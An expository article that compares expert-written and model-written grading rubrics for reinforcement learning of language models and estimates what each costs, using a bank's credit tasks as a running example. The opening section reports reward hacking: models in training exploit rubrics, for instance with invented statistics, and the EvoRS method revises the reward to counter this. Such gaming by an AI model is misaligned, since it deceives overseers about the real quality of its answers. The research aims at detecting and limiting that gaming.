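*EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) revises the reward every five training steps because a model keeps finding new exploits. An agent reads recent answers and their marks, looks for a fault in the reward, and proposes several changes to the criteria, how the grader scores them, or how the scores combine. For example, if answers contain invented statistics, a new accuracy criterion might barely lower a generally high mark, so the agent could add a penalty instead. The system tests each proposal on the same answers and adopts the best one if it fixes the fault without disturbing the marks of sound answers. Otherwise it keeps the existing reward.

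The researchers counted how often Qwen3-4B's writing showed hacking patterns they had defined beforehand. The rate was 7.7 before training, 13.8 and 14.7 after training with two kinds of fixed rubric, and 6.5 after training with EvoRS. EvoRS had a small advantage in writing quality, scoring 57.0 against 56.5 for the best alternative. Its advantage was larger in roleplay, where it raised the score from 60.9 to 65.7 and all four alternatives left the model slightly worse than before training.

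When the researchers trained a new model with the final reward system throughout, its roleplay score was only 60.6. Changing the criteria but not the scoring method gave 61.2. This suggests that a team can't reuse the finished reward for the next model and expect the same benefit.

EvoRS has so far been tested only on writing and roleplay, where few answers depend on specialist facts. The count of hacking patterns also includes only those the researchers defined. Shan and Shao warn that when rubrics and models change together, the criteria can drift from their original purpose, and the two can reinforce each other's errors. This would be a particular problem for the credit officer, who approved six criteria. After 500 steps the agent would have had 100 chances to change them, and there might be nobody at the bank who knew what behavior the model had learned. She could keep C1, C2 and C6 fixed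 and let the agent adjust the rest, though nobody has tested whether that would preserve the gains.

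## Criteria written by experts and by models

A language model can draft a rubric for the Tarn memo in under a minute, while PLawBench's lawyers and students took an average of three hours per task. Whether those hours are worth paying for depends on how much worse the model's draft is. Two studies measured the difference directly, one by training a model and the other by grading answers, and their results look very different.

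### Training on physicians' criteria and on a model's

Gunjal and colleagues also compared the physicians' rubrics with model-written ones in their smaller HealthBench experiment, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Who wrote the training rubrics | Score on the held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| A model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |

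The 1.1-point difference between the physicians' criteria and the model's in the first two rows is probably noise. In another of the paper's tables, what looks like the same method as the 35.9% run scores 37.2%, so two runs of one method may differ by 1.3 points.

The physicians' rubrics had an advantage, because physicians from the same group wrote the criteria for the test. But the model also had help from reference answers, which were presumably the physicians' ideal answers that come with HealthBench. If so, the model was turning a physician's answer into criteria. Without the reference answers, it lost 3.9 points.

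The test may also be too insensitive to show how much good criteria help. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and the models trained on those rubrics scored only between 31.1% and 34.2%. Rubrics from Qwen-7B did slightly better than those from Qwen-32B. A weak model seems to improve with almost any sensible rubric, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a similar model kept most of its gain when they removed half of the physicians' criteria.

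So a bank or a law firm can't conclude much from the result. General medical advice is widely published, but the Tarn memo depends on a clause in a private loan agreement. A model that drafts the rubric without applying that clause could write "States that Tarn's debt is 4.0 times its EBITDA", and training would then reward the mistake. No reference answer exists until a credit officer works one out. A stronger model in training would also need subtler criteria, because it already gets the obvious points right.

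### Grading with people's criteria and with a model's

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people's preferences were already known. Most are about general chat, coding and science. The researchers had seven model graders pick the better answer in each pair, changing only the rubric each grader used. The table shows how often four of the graders picked the answer people preferred.

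| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | People's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The paper calls this a 27% accuracy gap, meaning 27 percentage points. DeepSeek's accuracy, for example, rose from 57.8% to 84.9%, a relative increase of 47%. Across all seven graders, accuracy rose by between 22.1 and 28.3 points.

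On 100 of the pairs, two people chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, so poor grading doesn't explain the gap.

One question in the set is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate. A model could make the same mistake with Tarn if the finance director left out the loan agreement. Its rubric might check the division and give no credit for asking how the agreement defines EBITDA.

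The models' rubrics were often long as well. One method wrote 15.4 criteria per request on average but covered only 47.5% of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues call 72.6% of its criteria "hallucinated" because they match nothing in the human rubric. That label is too harsh, because most human rubrics have four to six items, so a list of 15 will nearly always contain many unmatched criteria, some of which may be reasonable.

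Adding more model-written criteria didn't help, but a few human-written ones did. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with just two randomly chosen human-written criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

Nine practitioners and PhD candidates, mostly in computing, wrote the rubrics, so the study tests careful human writers rather than doctors or lawyers. For each request, two of them wrote criteria separately without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

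### Why the two results can both be right

The simplest explanation is that the models had different information. In RubricBench they saw only the request, so the comparable row in Gunjal and colleagues' table is the one without a reference answer. In that row, the model also did worse than the physicians, but by only 2.8 points.

RubricBench also uses unusually deceptive pairs of answers. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs in which, for example, the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. That is why DeepSeek without a rubric did worse than guessing. Most answers that a model writes in training differ in more obvious ways.

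Suppose a tenth of the comparisons in a training run are as deceptive as those in RubricBench, where the model's rubrics pick the better answer 58% of the time and people's rubrics 85%. Suppose also that both are right 85% of the time on the rest. Overall, the model's rubrics are then right 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 58 = 82.3% of the time, which is 2.7 points below people's rubrics, compared with 27 points on the deceptive comparisons alone.

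But the share of deceptive answers may grow during training, because a model learns to write whatever earns points. If half of the comparisons were deceptive, the gap would be 13.5 points. Expert criteria could therefore matter more late in a long training run than a short experiment suggests, but neither study tested this.

### Physicians who edit a model's draft

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, looked for a cheaper way to use experts. They took 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers, and produced a set of rubrics called HealthRubrics in three steps:

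1. Three physicians chose the better answer, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions.
2. GPT-5.1 saw both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria.
3. A physician marked criteria that were wrong, unclear or missing, and a second physician checked the changes. Both had to approve the result, and about three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round.

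The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours at $24 an hour, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per rubric. If those hours include choosing the better answers, physicians spent only about a minute each time they reviewed a pair of answers or a list of up to 20 criteria, so many of the edits were probably light.

Lyu and colleagues then condensed the edited rubrics into 119 reusable principles. They sorted the criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and 21 types of task, grouped similar ones, and revised the results with physicians until they agreed. Under one principle, when only an examination or test could settle a question, the answer should state this, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk next step. For a new question, GPT-5.1 finds the matching principles, about 23 on average, and turns them into specific criteria without physician review.

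The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training with each kind of rubric. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med.

| Training rubrics | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts edited by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
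| Principles, 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

Physicians' edits to the criteria GPT-5.1 drafted raised scores by 4.1 points on HealthBench and 6.9 on medical reasoning, but lowered the safety and ethics score by 3.6. That drop doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' claim that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The drafts also reflect expert judgement, because GPT-5.1 had information about which answer the physicians preferred when it wrote them.

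On the same questions, the principles matched the edited rubrics on HealthBench but did worse on the other two tests. Their main advantage is that they can cover many more questions without taking more of physicians' time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a similar approach that starts from HealthBench's criteria and groups those that express the same idea.

A bank could write the principle "Uses the loan agreement's own definitions when testing a debt limit", and a model could turn it into a specific ratio for each borrower if it has the agreement and reads it correctly.

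How much experts edit a rubric also varies. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), which covers decisions about hospital inpatients, clinicians edited rubrics that a model had drafted. The spine specialists rewrote criteria they considered clinically wrong, while the obesity specialists mostly left the wording alone and marked whether the answer met each criterion. The software didn't let either group change the weights. An expert-reviewed rubric can therefore contain a lot of expert judgement or very little.

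Having a model expand an expert's criteria seems worse than having an expert edit a model's, since Sharma and colleagues found that the longer versions reduced agreement with people. In *Xpertbench*, ByteDance warns that when a model writes the criteria, the grader may reward answers that resemble its own training data. This concern also applies to the *Xpertbench* rubrics, which began as model drafts, although experts revised them.

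### Rubrics without experts

A model can research a question before writing criteria, as an expert does. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model runs several rounds of searches on each question to collect facts, requirements and common mistakes, then turns them into criteria with equal weights. No expert takes part, so the cost comes from running the model and the searches.

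The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with rubrics that GPT-5 produced in this way. Training on these rubrics led to higher scores than training on rubrics from existing datasets on three tests, lower scores on two and the same score on one. This isn't a clean comparison with experts, because the paper describes the existing rubrics as expert-authored, but models wrote two of the four sets, both from Gunjal and colleagues. The main comparisons also leave out rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without searching, so they can't show how much the searches helped.

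Search can produce criteria that are precise but not very important. For a question about whether artificial turf damages the lungs, one group of GPT-5's criteria gives credit for stating how many litres of air a player breathes per minute. Mei and colleagues count 96.4% of GPT-5's rubrics as "verifiable", but their measure is based only on numerical thresholds, so a criterion such as "Advises going to hospital now" wouldn't count.

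In another experiment, the model in training wrote its own criteria over several rounds, and nobody outside the training loop approved them. A 30-billion-parameter model's score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used models to produce the roughly 110,000 rubrics in *RubricHub*. Several models drafted criteria for each request while looking at an answer, and a model merged the drafts. It then compared two very good answers and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional. People only checked the grader, by marking 940 criteria. At the $177 per task that Chen, Li and colleagues paid for expert rubrics, 110,000 would cost about $19.5 million.

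When Li and colleagues replaced the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions with their own, the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. Much of the gain may come from using newer models to write the criteria. On Li and colleagues' own medical questions, the model trained with their full method scored 66.2, and the one trained on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single attempt scored 60.9. The comparison included no expert-written rubrics. Li and colleagues also left out negative criteria during training because the grader applied them unreliably, so the reward couldn't deduct points for bad advice.

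The table shows where experts come in and what they cost.

| Approach | What experts do | Expert cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full expert rubric (LexRubric) | Write the answer and the criteria | About $177 per task |
| Edited draft (HealthRubrics) | Choose the better answer and correct the draft | About $2.16 per rubric |
| Principles (ClinAlign) | Agree on 119 principles | Nothing for each new question |
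| Automated research (DR-Rubric) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Large-scale generation (RubricHub) | Nothing for each rubric, but people check the grader | Nothing for each rubric |

### Deciding which tasks get an expert

Suppose the bank has 1,000 credit tasks. It could divide them like this:

1. **Set aside the tasks that need a full expert rubric.** These are the ones where a wrong criterion could do serious harm, or where the answer depends on private documents or unwritten practice. Tarn's certificate qualifies on both counts. So do tasks in a benchmark that the bank will use to choose a model, because one rubric there affects every comparison.
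2. **Run a trial on each remaining kind of task.** On about 30 tasks of each kind, an officer writes criteria without seeing a draft, and a model drafts its own. A second officer then edits a copy of the draft. Other officers choose the better answer in five pairs per task, including some where the worse answer is longer or the request lacks a key fact.
3. **Compare the three rubrics.** If the draft picks the officers' preferred answer about as often as the expert rubric does, a draft with spot checks is enough. If only the edited version keeps up, the officers should edit every draft. If neither does, that kind of task needs full expert rubrics.

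With 150 pairs, the margin of error on each rubric's accuracy is at least 6 percentage points. The trial would detect a gap as large as RubricBench's but not a gap of 3 points, so the cheaper option is reasonable when the difference is small.

Before an officer opens a draft to edit it, she should write down the two or three criteria that would decide her own mark, so that the draft doesn't influence her choice. For Tarn, these would be the breach and the rejected add-back. RubricBench's result with two human criteria suggests that even a short list is useful.

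Suppose officers write full rubrics for 100 tasks, edit drafts for 400, and check a random tenth of the drafts for the other 500. If an officer costs $100 an hour and needs three hours to write a full rubric and 15 minutes to edit or check a draft, the total cost is $30,000 + $10,000 + $1,250 = $41,250. Full rubrics for all 1,000 tasks would cost $300,000.

Spot checks give only limited assurance. If the officer finds no serious fault in the 50 drafts she checks, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 6%, which could still mean nearly 30 bad rubrics among the 500. If she does find one, she should look for the same fault in drafts for similar tasks. If it recurs, the bank should have officers edit every draft of that kind.
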